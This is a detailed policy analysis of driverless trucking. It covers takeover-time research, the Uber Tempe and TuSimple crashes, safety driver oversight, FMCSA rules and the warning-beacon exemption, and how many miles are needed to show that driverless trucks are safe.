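The most relevant experiment with truck drivers gives encouraging results. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, tested professional drivers in a prototype Mercedes-Benz truck on a German test track and analysed data from 20 of the 27 they recruited. The truck drove itself along four-kilometre straights at about 56 miles per hour, among other vehicles, while the drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet.

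The drivers received warnings to take over, and in some trials the truck also twitched towards the side of its lane. When their hands were off the wheel, drivers took an average of 0.73 seconds to touch it and 1.09 seconds to noticeably steer or use a pedal. The slowest took 2.31 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a truck travels about 104 feet in 1.09 seconds and 220 feet in 2.31 seconds. Drivers reacted faster when the truck twitched, averaging 0.84 seconds, perhaps because they felt it move.

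Lotz and colleagues acknowledged that these times are close to the best anyone could expect. Two of the three researchers worked for Daimler Truck, which makes the vehicle, but the test's design is a bigger reason for caution. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and began with several practice takeovers, and the drivers had to take the wheel for every bend. They had little chance to become bored or forget that a warning might come. For safety reasons, the researchers put no obstacles on the track, and they did not measure how well the drivers kept the truck in its lane after taking over.

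Other studies have found much longer times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 sets of results in which takeovers took 2.72 seconds on average, with the means of individual sets ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In an experiment reported in 2024 by DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to get their hands on the wheel, about seven times as long as the truck drivers in Germany. Four participants never tried to take over.

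The results vary partly because studies measure response time differently. One may stop timing when a hand touches the wheel, and another when the driver steers deliberately. The studies also differ in their tasks, warnings and drivers. A minority of drivers usually take much longer than the rest, which an average does not show. If a company designed its safety procedures around a 2.72-second response, many of its drivers could not respond that quickly.

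Giving drivers more warning helps, up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes research in which people reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues found that studies recommended 5 to 15 seconds' warning in total, which left drivers an average of six seconds after taking over. To have those six seconds, a driver who takes over in 2.65 seconds, the average in those studies, needs about 8.7 seconds' warning, or about 825 feet at 65 miles per hour. If the warning comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong and assume it is a false alarm.

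Real vehicles do not always give that much notice. In road tests of two cars for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025), the request to take over came about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have reacted too late, so the driver had to spot the problem before the system did, as a safety driver does.

Simulators let researchers stage emergencies that would be too dangerous on a road, but the people in them know they can't be hurt. This may not distort reaction times much. In an earlier simulator study by Lotz and colleagues, truck drivers averaged 1.35 seconds over 755 takeovers, not far from the test-track result. Liang and colleagues warn that other studies have sometimes found a large gap between simulators and real cars. A more serious limitation, which test tracks share, is that participants know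 researchers have probably planned something for them, while a safety driver may have gone months without an emergency.

FMCSA has commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to run two simulator studies of truck drivers. FMCSA's *Human Factors Considerations in Commercial Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* describes plans to test about 100 drivers at automation Levels 2 and 3, partly to learn how distractions and training affect takeovers. The institute was still recruiting for that study in April 2024, according to FMCSA's *Human Factors in ADAS and ADS-equipped CMVs* (2024).

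The other study, described in FMCSA's *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications*, will involve about 80 drivers who share a trip with a Level 4 truck. In a privacy assessment, FMCSA (2025) describes a 17-hour session, long enough to cover a full 14-hour working day. This should reveal more about fatigue than a 45-minute drive. But because a Level 4 system does not prompt the driver for help, the study may reveal little about how well a tired person would catch the system's mistakes.

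### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an ADS killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the system's data and cameras, including one that faced the operator.

The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and disregarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. By then, the car could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limit Uber had set. The system was designed not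 to brake hard only to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left.

The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

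About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. She might have done reasonably well in a takeover experiment. Before the crash, though, no alert sounded until it was too late to help.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to make notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. That person sometimes had to look away from the road to record events on a tablet, and had no colleague in the car who might spot a hazard or object to phone use.

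The camera could have replaced some of that supervision, but managers rarely watched the video. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which should have suggested that the problem was common. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last three months of 2017.

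The crash shows that putting someone in the driver's seat does not ensure that they supervise, and that it is dangerous to design a machine on the assumption that they will. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because it and Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A single crash cannot show how often safety drivers fail, and Uber's cars had driven the route where it happened about 50,000 times.

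### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, an automated truck owned by the developer TuSimple veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and scraped a concrete barrier. A safety driver and a test engineer were aboard, and nobody was hurt. Most of the public detail comes from the company rather than from an independent reconstruction like those the National Transportation Safety Board produces.

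According to TuSimple's report to NHTSA, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the two people in the truck tried to switch on the automated driving system before its computer was ready. The truck then carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old, according to an internal account obtained by The Wall Street Journal. A truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the truck turned sharply left across a lane of the highway. The safety driver took the wheel and prevented a worse crash, but the left front of the truck still touched the barrier.

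TuSimple blamed human error, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that this was misleading. They said the truck should not have let anyone engage a system that wasn't working, obeyed a command even a few hundredths of a second old, or turned so sharply at 65 miles per hour. The researchers' argument is stronger. The people in the cab did make a mistake, but a well-designed system would have made it harmless, and TuSimple itself added automated checks afterwards.

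The crash supports both sides of the debate over human supervision. An alert safety driver with their hands near the wheel probably prevented serious harm. But the driver could not prevent the contact, and the crew had helped cause the emergency. A safety driver can prevent harm but can also introduce errors, particularly when control passes between the human and the machine.

TuSimple pointed out that this was the first crash it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing. Human drivers had supervised nearly all of those miles, so the record measures the combined performance of the ADS and its safety drivers. TuSimple (2023) later announced that FMCSA had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one, but neither outcome shows that the system was safe.

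### What a person aboard is good for

People are good at making sense of situations they have never seen before. If a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or a farmer is trying to get cattle off the highway, a human understands at once what they want. These situations usually develop slowly enough for a person to look up and think. But when a pedestrian steps into the road, the safety driver may have two seconds, and a machine that brakes immediately has the advantage.

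Someone in the cab can also deal with the truck itself. They might smell an overheating brake, tighten a strap on a shifting load, or restart a refrigeration unit before its cargo spoils. After a breakdown they can set out warning triangles and help the repair crew. At a crash scene they can check on injured people, call for help, and tell the police what is in the trailer.

Most of these jobs begin after the truck has stopped or while nothing urgent is happening. A person who had just slept in the berth for five hours could do them well. The practical reasons for having someone aboard therefore mainly support carrying an observer who knows trucks and can drive if necessary, rather than someone who watches the road all day. The developer Aurora has carried observers in self-driving trucks.

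Remote assistants and roadside crews could take over part of the work. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in September 2026 that PrePass and the developer Kodiak were connecting driverless trucks to roadside enforcement, so that officers could check a truck's inspection information electronically and decide whether to let it pass. But a roadside crew may take an hour to reach a breakdown, and a remote assistant cannot give first aid.

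Developers reply, more fundamentally, that a driverless truck must be designed to operate without a human to catch its mistakes. If it still needs one, it isn't ready to run driverless, and putting a tired person in the seat does not make it ready.

Uber's engineers delayed automatic braking in the car that crashed in Tempe partly because they expected the human operator to act. The operator's presence allowed them to accept a weaker automated system. Uber later removed the delay and changed how the system predicted people's movements. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed the woman.

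But the reply describes what a Level 4 truck is supposed to do, and a company can wrongly believe that its truck meets the standard. Safety drivers are still useful while developers test whether it does. It is harder to decide when the evidence is good enough to remove them, because a safety driver who never has to step in may be supervising an excellent system or may have been lucky with the traffic.

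### How companies choose and monitor safety drivers

According to the NTSB's investigation, Uber required applicants for safety driver jobs to be at least 21, with few recent traffic violations and one to three years' driving experience, depending on their age. They did not need the commercial licence required to drive a heavy truck, because the test vehicles were too light. Truck developers therefore start with people who have more relevant skills.

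Uber's training lasted at least three weeks. Trainees learned the company's rules and the system's limitations, practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and passed written and driving tests. They then drove on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready. Uber taught them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and one foot just above the brake.

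The operator in the Tempe crash had completed this training and had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system and fatigue as factors in the crash. More careful selection or a longer course might therefore have made little difference. No one was checking whether she still did the job as she had learned to.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the other took notes and also kept watch. TuSimple used a similar crew in 2022, with a safety driver and an engineer.

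A second person helps most if the two do not lose concentration at the same time. If each misses one hazard in ten, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two people on the same empty highway at 4 a.m. are likely to do worse, because they may both be sleepy or deep in the same conversation.

Uber also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. This corrected the main weakness of the old camera, which only recorded. The new camera cannot detect every lapse, because someone can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. The delay before the chime also matters, because a truck at highway speed travels nearly 300 feet in the first three seconds of a glance at a phone.

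Uber limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Under that limit, two people taking turns could supervise a truck for eight hours. They would need a third person to reach the 11 hours of driving that federal rules allow an ordinary driver. If Congress required a safety driver in every automated truck, regulators would need to consider whether 11 hours is too long for one person to supervise a truck.

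### Supervising an apprentice and supervising a machine

A safety driver can take the controls at once, while an experienced driver beside an apprentice can do little more than coach. But the apprentice's supervisor probably finds it easier to pay attention. A beginner makes small errors every day, such as braking late or drifting wide in a turn, so the supervisor always has something to watch for. The supervisor was once a beginner too and can guess what an 18-year-old will find difficult. An ADS can drive smoothly for weeks and then fail in a way that no human driver would, like the truck that executed an old steering command. Driving experience does little to help a safety driver predict such failures.

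Apprentices also watch the road, so if the experienced driver's mind wanders for ten seconds, a licensed driver is still looking through the windscreen. A safety driver whose mind wanders leaves only the ADS monitoring the road, and the safety driver is there to catch the ADS's errors.

Spear objected to cameras in the apprentice pilot because the cab already contained a supervisor. That objection is much weaker for an automated truck, where the supervisor is the person most likely to stop paying attention and a camera that sounds an alarm may be the only way to detect the lapse.

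If supervision of an automated truck ended the way an apprentice's did, a developer might have to show that the truck can handle merging, roadworks and a burst tyre on a particular route. The apprenticeship pilot's minimum of 240 driving hours would not be enough, because a truck travelling at 60 miles per hour would cover only 14,400 miles in that time, far too few to reveal rare failures.

A software update that improves an ADS in roadworks might make it worse at something else, whereas an apprentice who has learned to merge will still be able to merge next month. A sensible rule would require the company to bring the safety driver back for a time after a major update, or to show by other tests that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

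## How federal rules treat a truck with nobody in the cab

Federal law neither forbids nor expressly allows a company to run a heavy truck with nobody in it. FMCSA's rules assign many duties to "the driver" because the people who wrote them assumed every truck would have one, but no rule requires it.

### Why a truck may run without a driver

FMCSA used to hold that a trained driver had to be behind the wheel, whatever the truck could do by itself. In October 2018, DOT announced in its guidance on automated vehicles that FMCSA would no longer assume that the driver is human or that a human is aboard.

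Federal rules require anyone who operates a commercial truck to hold a licence, take drug tests and stop driving after 11 hours. If an automated driving system does all the driving, these requirements apply to nobody. The company must still maintain the truck, keep records and submit to inspections. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) gave driverless trucks limited relief but required companies to comply with all the other trucking rules that applied to them.

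FMCSA does not extend this reasoning to every duty. Its rule on warning triangles also requires "the driver" to put them out, but the agency treated the rule as binding on trucks without a driver and made companies ask for relief. This distinction makes practical sense because limits on driving hours protect the public from tired drivers, whereas triangles protect motorists from a stopped truck, which is just as dangerous to hit when its cab is empty. But the rules don't state the distinction, so companies depend on FMCSA's judgement about which duties still apply, which the agency could change or a court could reject.

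NHTSA's vehicle standards cause less trouble, because developers mostly fit their systems to ordinary trucks with a steering wheel and pedals. A human needs those controls to drive the truck outside its operating domain. In June 2026 NHTSA dropped the brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed never to have a human driver, and its head said the agency would consider dropping the steering wheel requirement too, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Robotaxi companies benefit most from the brake pedal change.

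Companies must also report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021 and amended for the third time in 2025. The duty applies if the ADS was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not anyone was aboard. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

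In the passage of the order that FMCSA quotes in its waiver terms, any impact with another road user or with property counts as a crash if it allegedly causes damage or injury. A truck can be involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two cars behind it. The order does not require companies to report how far their trucks have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the crash reports alone.

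### Inspections, police stops and breakdowns

Before setting off, a driver must be satisfied that the brakes, tyres, lights and other essential parts work. When a truck has no driver, the company's technicians make these checks at the terminal. Specially trained company staff also carry out a more thorough pre-trip inspection, which the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance designed for driverless trucks. Officers along the route can then clear the truck electronically, through links such as the one Kodiak and PrePass are setting up.

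Under that system a company largely inspects its own trucks, which is worrying because some trucking companies neglect maintenance. But state officers stop only a small share of ordinary trucks, while a company that follows the procedure examines a driverless truck before every trip. Officers can still stop a driverless truck that has an obvious fault.

The load is harder to check with nobody in the cab. Federal rules require a driver to examine the cargo and its straps before leaving, again within the first 50 miles, and then every three hours or 150 miles, whichever comes first, as well as at each change of duty status. A sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open is exempt, so a sealed trailer of groceries can go the roughly 240 miles from Dallas to Houston without a stop. A flatbed carrying steel pipe would need somebody to meet it on the way, unless FMCSA accepted cameras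 or sensors on the straps instead.

When police signal an ordinary truck to pull over, the driver stops and hands over a licence and other documents. A driverless truck has to recognise the signal and stop by itself, and a remote employee then speaks to the officer. Lockridge reported in September that FMCSA is developing common procedures for police, firefighters and towing companies. These could cover how to tell whether the ADS is on, reach the remote operator, switch the system off and move the truck. For now, companies write their own instructions, and a firefighter who has learned one company's procedure may arrive at a crash involving another company's truck.

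The lack of a driver is a more urgent problem when the cargo may be hazardous, because rescuers at a crash need to know within minutes whether a trailer holds chlorine or cooking oil. They normally get that information from the driver or from papers in the cab. In December 2025, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, the DOT agency responsible for such cargo, asked for public comments on how its rules should work when nobody is aboard. One possibility is for the truck to send its location and cargo details to rescuers automatically.

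In a breakdown, the ADS has to bring the truck to a safe stop, and a remote employee sends a repair crew. Developers install duplicate steering and braking systems so that one failure does not leave the truck out of control. In the Bloomberg column *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads*, Black (2026) counted slightly more than 3,600 fatal crashes in 2024 involving trucks over 19,500 pounds, of which mechanical failure of the truck probably caused only about 50, or under 2 percent. The lack of a mechanic in the cab is therefore not a major danger in itself, and the main danger of a stopped truck is that somebody may drive into it.

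### Warning triangles and the refusal of 2024

A driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder, other than for traffic, must switch on the hazard lights and set out warning devices within ten minutes. Most drivers carry three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the driver places them about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Near a bend or hilltop, the driver must put one farther back, up to 500 feet away, where approaching motorists can see it in time.

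In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked FMCSA for an exemption to let trucks with a Level 4 system use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. They wanted it to cover every company with similar trucks and to allow any arrangement of lights "of similar effectiveness". According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the notice that announced the decision, 25 commenters broadly supported the request, 25 had concerns and one was neutral. The supporters included ATA, technology companies, the National Fraternal Order of Police and the Institute for Safer Trucking, which was worried about drivers walking along highways with triangles. OOIDA and several unions thought the evidence was too weak.

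The companies relied on two studies from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track, half by day and half by night. Aurora parked a truck on the shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted, for example by moving over. It alternated eight minutes of beacons with eight minutes of triangles at four kinds of location, in daylight and darkness.

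Overall, slightly more motorists responded to Aurora's beacons than to the triangles, but triangles did better in five of the eight combinations of location and lighting. FMCSA also pointed out that neither study had tested a stopped truck with no warning device. Motorists may have been reacting to the truck itself, in which case the two devices would look equally effective even if neither worked. This is the most damaging criticism of the studies, and a few more hours of testing could have answered it.

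FMCSA put more weight than it should have on another result. In the daytime test just after a curve, all 12 people who met the triangles noticed the truck, but only 9 of the 12 who met the beacons did. The agency called the beacons "significantly worse" there. If the devices were equally noticeable and three of the 24 people were going to miss the truck anyway, the chance that all three would be in the beacon group is about 11 percent:

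$$\frac{\binom{12}{3}}{\binom{24}{3}}=\frac{220}{2024}\approx 0.11$$

That is a reason to test more people on curves, but it is weak evidence that the beacons are worse.

The stronger argument about curves is that a beacon on the cab is roughly 55 feet in front of the trailer's rear doors, while the farthest triangle may be 200 feet behind them. If motorists could see each device from the same distance, the triangle would warn them 255 feet earlier, which is 2.7 seconds at 65 miles per hour. A bright light makes up the difference on a straight road because people can see it from much farther away, but it can't do so around a blind bend, where a triangle 500 feet back would give nearly six seconds more warning than the beacon.

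FMCSA refused the request in December 2024. It objected to the data, the vague description of the lights, and the nationwide scope, and invited the companies to submit a narrower application.

After the refusal, a company could still run driverless trucks, but only if it could get a person to a stopped truck within ten minutes to set out warning triangles. A crew driving at 60 miles per hour covers ten miles in that time, so even under ideal conditions one crew could serve only 20 miles of road, ten in each direction, and the route from Dallas to Houston would need about 12 crews. Putting one person in each truck would be cheaper until many trucks were on the road at once. The rule therefore came close to requiring a human operator in each truck, although an observer would have satisfied it.

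### From the lawsuit to the five-year exemption

Aurora challenged FMCSA's refusal in court in 2025, but the agency granted the company a waiver before the court ruled. In *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025), Aurora announced on 9 October that it had permission to use the lights. It then planned to drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025).

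The permission was a waiver, which FMCSA can grant without public comment but for no more than three months. The agency issued one after another. FMCSA (2026) granted the spring waiver in a letter to Aurora on 8 April, and FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) covered the last period, from 10 July to 9 October. The statute reserves waivers for "unique events", and a year of ordinary freight runs does not seem to fit that description. Still, the repeated waivers let FMCSA collect data while it considered a longer exemption.

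The October 2025 terms dealt with several of the weaknesses FMCSA had found in the original request:

- The lights had to be amber, meet a set brightness standard, and be at least 100 inches above the ground, with one facing backwards on each side of the cab and one facing forwards.
- They needed a second power source in case the first failed.
- The trucks had to operate mainly on interstates and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials.
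- Companies had to report any crash within five days if the lights were on, or should have been.
- At the end of each waiver, companies had to report their mileage and how often, where and why the lights had come on.

However, FMCSA agreed to let any company with Level 4 trucks join by certifying that it met the conditions, and Kodiak did. A pre-emption clause stopped states from enforcing conflicting rules against trucks on interstate trips. The clause would probably not override a state law requiring a person in the cab, because a truck can use the beacons just as well with someone aboard.

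Aurora reported in its application for a five-year exemption that 34 of its trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles under the first waiver. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), which summarises the application, adds that the lights had been on for nearly 10 hours in total without a malfunction, and that nobody had hit one of the stopped trucks.

The mileage is irrelevant because the lights work only when the truck is stopped. By the 3/n rule, ten stopped hours without a collision rule out only rates above 0.3 an hour, or about one collision every 3.3 hours, and no one thought the rate was that high. Aurora's figures are useful evidence that the lights switch on reliably, which the 2022 studies had not tested, but almost no evidence about whether the lights prevent crashes.

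The public comments on the new application raised familiar arguments. CDLLife quotes one objector who feared that motorists might not recognise a stopped truck until they were "dangerously close". The Texas Trucking Association supported Aurora and suggested that FMCSA consider the lights for all trucks eventually.

FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. It covers Aurora and any other company that notifies the agency and meets the conditions, according to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026). The lights must now come on within five minutes rather than ten, which is still a long time given that a computer can turn them on in a second. Companies must report every year. FMCSA concluded from Aurora's studies and test data that, under the new conditions, the lights would be at least as safe as triangles.

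That conclusion is reasonable for a straight interstate. The lights start working well before anyone could walk back with a triangle, they don't blow over, and nobody has to stand in traffic. It is less convincing for bends and hilltops, where FMCSA's own 2024 objection still applies. An ADS can often choose where to stop, so a condition requiring it to avoid such places when the fault allows would have been easy to add.

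### What DOT plans to change

The exemption settles one rule for five years. FMCSA has been asking for comments on the rest since 2018, and DOT's strategy of September 2026 again promised new regulations without making any. According to Lockridge, the planned proposal could amend the rules on:

- commercial licences and drivers' qualifications;
- drug and alcohol testing;
- driving and operating a truck;
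- parts and accessories;
- inspection, repair and maintenance.

That list does not include the hours-of-service rules, although they are among the least suited to driverless trucks. FMCSA missed its August date for the proposal, and the strategy did not set a new one. In late October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described DOT as still working on the update. After a proposal, the agency has to take comments and write a final rule, which often takes more than a year, so companies will probably rely on FMCSA's current interpretation well into 2027.

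DOT has not announced whether the rules would require anyone to be aboard or to monitor the truck remotely. Its other decisions suggest that it does not intend to require a person in every cab. FMCSA spent a year replacing warning triangles with automatic lights, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected someone to be there to set out the triangles. A requirement for remote staff is more likely. In 2023 the agency already favoured applying the ordinary driver rules to people who steer trucks remotely, and NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance to cover remote assistance.

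NHTSA also plans to develop standards for how well an ADS must drive. These could eventually require a system to meet a minimum level of performance before it goes on public roads, a requirement that critics such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety say is missing. The agency is still preparing an advance notice, in which it asks the public what a rule should contain, so a binding standard is probably years away. In the meantime, trucks will run without drivers, and their developers will decide when they are ready.

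### Where driverless trucks were running in late 2026

At the end of April 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving, after four years of running that route and others with safety drivers aboard. About two weeks later, PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because it was concerned about prototype parts in the truck, and Aurora agreed. Aurora maintained that the truck did not need the person, who was only an observer.

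For the next year, Aurora's "driverless" service usually had somebody behind the wheel, although no regulator had asked for this. A truck maker, an insurer or a large customer can insist on an occupant whatever the law allows, and can change that requirement faster than Congress can change the law. The observer's presence also makes the safety record harder to interpret. The miles are a fair test of the automated driving system (ADS) if the observer never touched the controls, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of whether that happened.

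Aurora planned to run its next generation of trucks without the observer. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported their launch in July. The trucks use International's LT tractor, so PACCAR's objection does not apply to them. Roush, which fits the equipment, aimed to produce them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks in the spring, according to FMCSA, and expected to have more than 200 equipped for Level 4 by the end of the year.

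Those totals include miles driven with people in the trucks. Aurora reported about 250,000 driverless miles from the launch to January 2026, including miles with an observer. Its trucks covered twice that distance in the three months of the first waiver alone, so they must have had a safety driver for at least half of the waiver miles.

Kodiak began differently, with trucks that carry sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of west Texas and New Mexico. They run with empty cabs, largely on private roads with little other traffic. On long highway routes, the company was still using safety drivers in September, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that its safety case was 93 percent complete. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The percentage measures progress through the company's own list, not how safe the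 truck is, and the last few items may well be the hardest.

Gatik makes short, repeated deliveries between warehouses and shops. Black rode eight miles in one of its 30-foot box trucks in Denison, Texas, with the chief engineer beside him and nobody behind the wheel. The truck slowed for a pedestrian on the shoulder and handled several traffic lights. Black also lists Bot Auto among the companies that have begun commercial freight service without drivers. He notes that these first services use more people, riding along or monitoring remotely, than the companies eventually plan to use.

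More automated trucking services are starting, including one that Volvo and its partners launched in Texas in October, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). A commercial launch does not necessarily mean an empty cab, since companies also haul paying freight with safety drivers. In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test automated trucks, days after the Teamsters sued to overturn the state's rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

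### What the safety record can show so far

None of these companies has reported a fatal crash involving a truck with no driver. Black also reports that Gatik's trucks had not been in any crash by June 2026. In *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, Fong (2026) is otherwise sceptical of the industry but thinks better sensors have largely overcome the worry that a failure on a freeway could be disastrous. Better sensors are a reason to expect fewer crashes, but we can only find out whether there are fewer from miles driven on the road.

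Large trucks drove about 330 billion miles in 2023, so that year's 5,472 deaths work out to 1.7 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless trucks would need to drive about 180 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was lower.

Aurora's 250,000 miles are about a seventh of 1 percent of that. An ordinary fleet driving the same distance would have had roughly a 1 in 240 chance of being involved in a death, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence about safety. Even if all the companies together had driven ten times as far by the end of 2026, their total would still be less than 2 percent.

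Aurora's trucks averaged about 14,700 miles each in three months under the first waiver, a rate of about 59,000 miles a year. At that pace, 200 trucks would take about 15 years to cover 180 million miles, and 1,000 trucks would take about three. Either fleet could get there sooner if its trucks ran through the night.

Even then, a safer fleet might fail the test. Driverless trucks with exactly half the ordinary death rate would still be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over 180 million miles, and would have only a 22 percent chance of none. If any deaths occurred, the companies would need to drive considerably farther to show that their trucks were safer. The national average is also too easy a standard for trucks that stay on interstates in good weather, since interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Meeting a stricter standard would probably take even more miles.

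Less severe crashes happen much more often, so counting them can produce an answer sooner. The table uses the crash rates from FMCSA's plan for the apprentice pilot. The last column assumes 200 trucks, each driving 59,000 miles a year.

| Event | Ordinary rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.7 | 180 million | 15 years |
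| Crash with an injury | 38 | 7.9 million | 8 months |
| Any crash | 170 | 1.8 million | 8 weeks |

Any sizable fleet will have some minor crashes, because other people will run into its trucks. Researchers would therefore count the crashes and compare rates, which takes more miles than the table suggests but far fewer than comparing death rates. Within a year or two, a few hundred trucks could drive enough miles to show whether driverless trucks injure people much more or much less often than ordinary ones.

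The comparison has to use the same definition of a crash for driverless and human-driven trucks. NHTSA's order covers many minor crashes that a human driver would never report to the police, so comparing its counts with police records would make driverless trucks look worse than they are. In Black's analysis of fatal crashes between trucks and other vehicles, the other motorist was three times as likely as the truck driver to be responsible. An ADS might still avoid some of the crashes that other motorists cause by braking earlier, so researchers should count those as well as the ones the truck caused.

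A low rate of minor crashes would not guarantee a low death rate. A driverless truck might almost never clip a mirror or drift out of its lane, as human drivers often do, yet fail badly once in ten million miles when it meets something its developers had not imagined. Its safety record would look excellent for years. Regulators would have to examine each serious failure closely, including near misses, rather than wait for a change in average crash rates.

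Much of the information needed for a better assessment already exists. Under the waivers, companies had to give FMCSA their total mileage and reports of certain crashes, but they could ask the agency to keep business information confidential. If FMCSA published each company's mileage, separated by whether a safety driver, an observer or nobody was aboard, outsiders could combine it with NHTSA's crash reports to calculate crash rates.

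## Jobs, wages and the cost of keeping a driver in the cab

Under a human-operator requirement, a company must pay someone to ride in a truck that can drive itself. The truck may also have to stop whenever that person needs to rest, depending on how the hours-of-service rules classify them. The wages cost the company much more than the stops.

### How the hours limits apply to someone who isn't driving

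Federal rules define driving time as all time spent at the driving controls of a truck in operation. FMCSA's *Hours of Service Definitions* (2020) applies this even to a driver stuck on a blocked highway, who must record the wait as driving. A safety driver's time at the controls therefore counts towards the 11-hour limit.

An observer is harder to classify, because the approach FMCSA favoured in 2019 depends on both where the person sits and whether they must take control. An observer in the driver's seat, like the one Aurora carried at PACCAR's request, could count as either driving or on duty but not driving. In the passenger seat, the observer would count as on duty but not driving, which is how FMCSA tells driver trainers to record their training time. An observer might therefore gain hours by moving to the passenger seat, without making the truck any safer.

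The hours limits restrict only driving, so an observer who never drives could ride for 17 hours without breaking them. But an observer who has to drive the last few miles from the highway to a warehouse must finish driving within 14 hours of starting work, and at 60 miles per hour the truck can cover at most 840 miles in that time.

A company might do best to let the driver sleep while the truck drives itself. If time in the berth counted as rest, as FMCSA suggested in 2019, the truck could cover 600 miles in ten hours and the driver would wake with a full 11 hours of driving time available. FMCSA has not made this a rule.

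A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would direct FMCSA to clarify that the hours-of-service rules do not apply when an ADS is driving with no human driver on board. The bill would leave open whether they apply when an observer is in the cab.

### A 1,000-mile trip

At an average of 60 miles per hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes 16.7 hours of driving. An ordinary driver can cover 660 miles in the 11 hours allowed. FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* also requires a half-hour break from driving after eight hours at the wheel. The driver must then rest for ten hours before covering the last 340 miles:

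$$11+0.5+10+5.7=27.2\text{ hours}$$

A truck with nobody aboard needs 16.7 hours plus stops to make the trip. If fuel and inspections take an hour, it arrives 9.5 hours before the ordinary truck. According to *Rethinking the clock* (Garner-Bunch, 2026), FMCSA is planning two pilot programs that would give ordinary drivers more flexibility over delays and rest. The gap would stay large unless drivers could also rest for less time in total.

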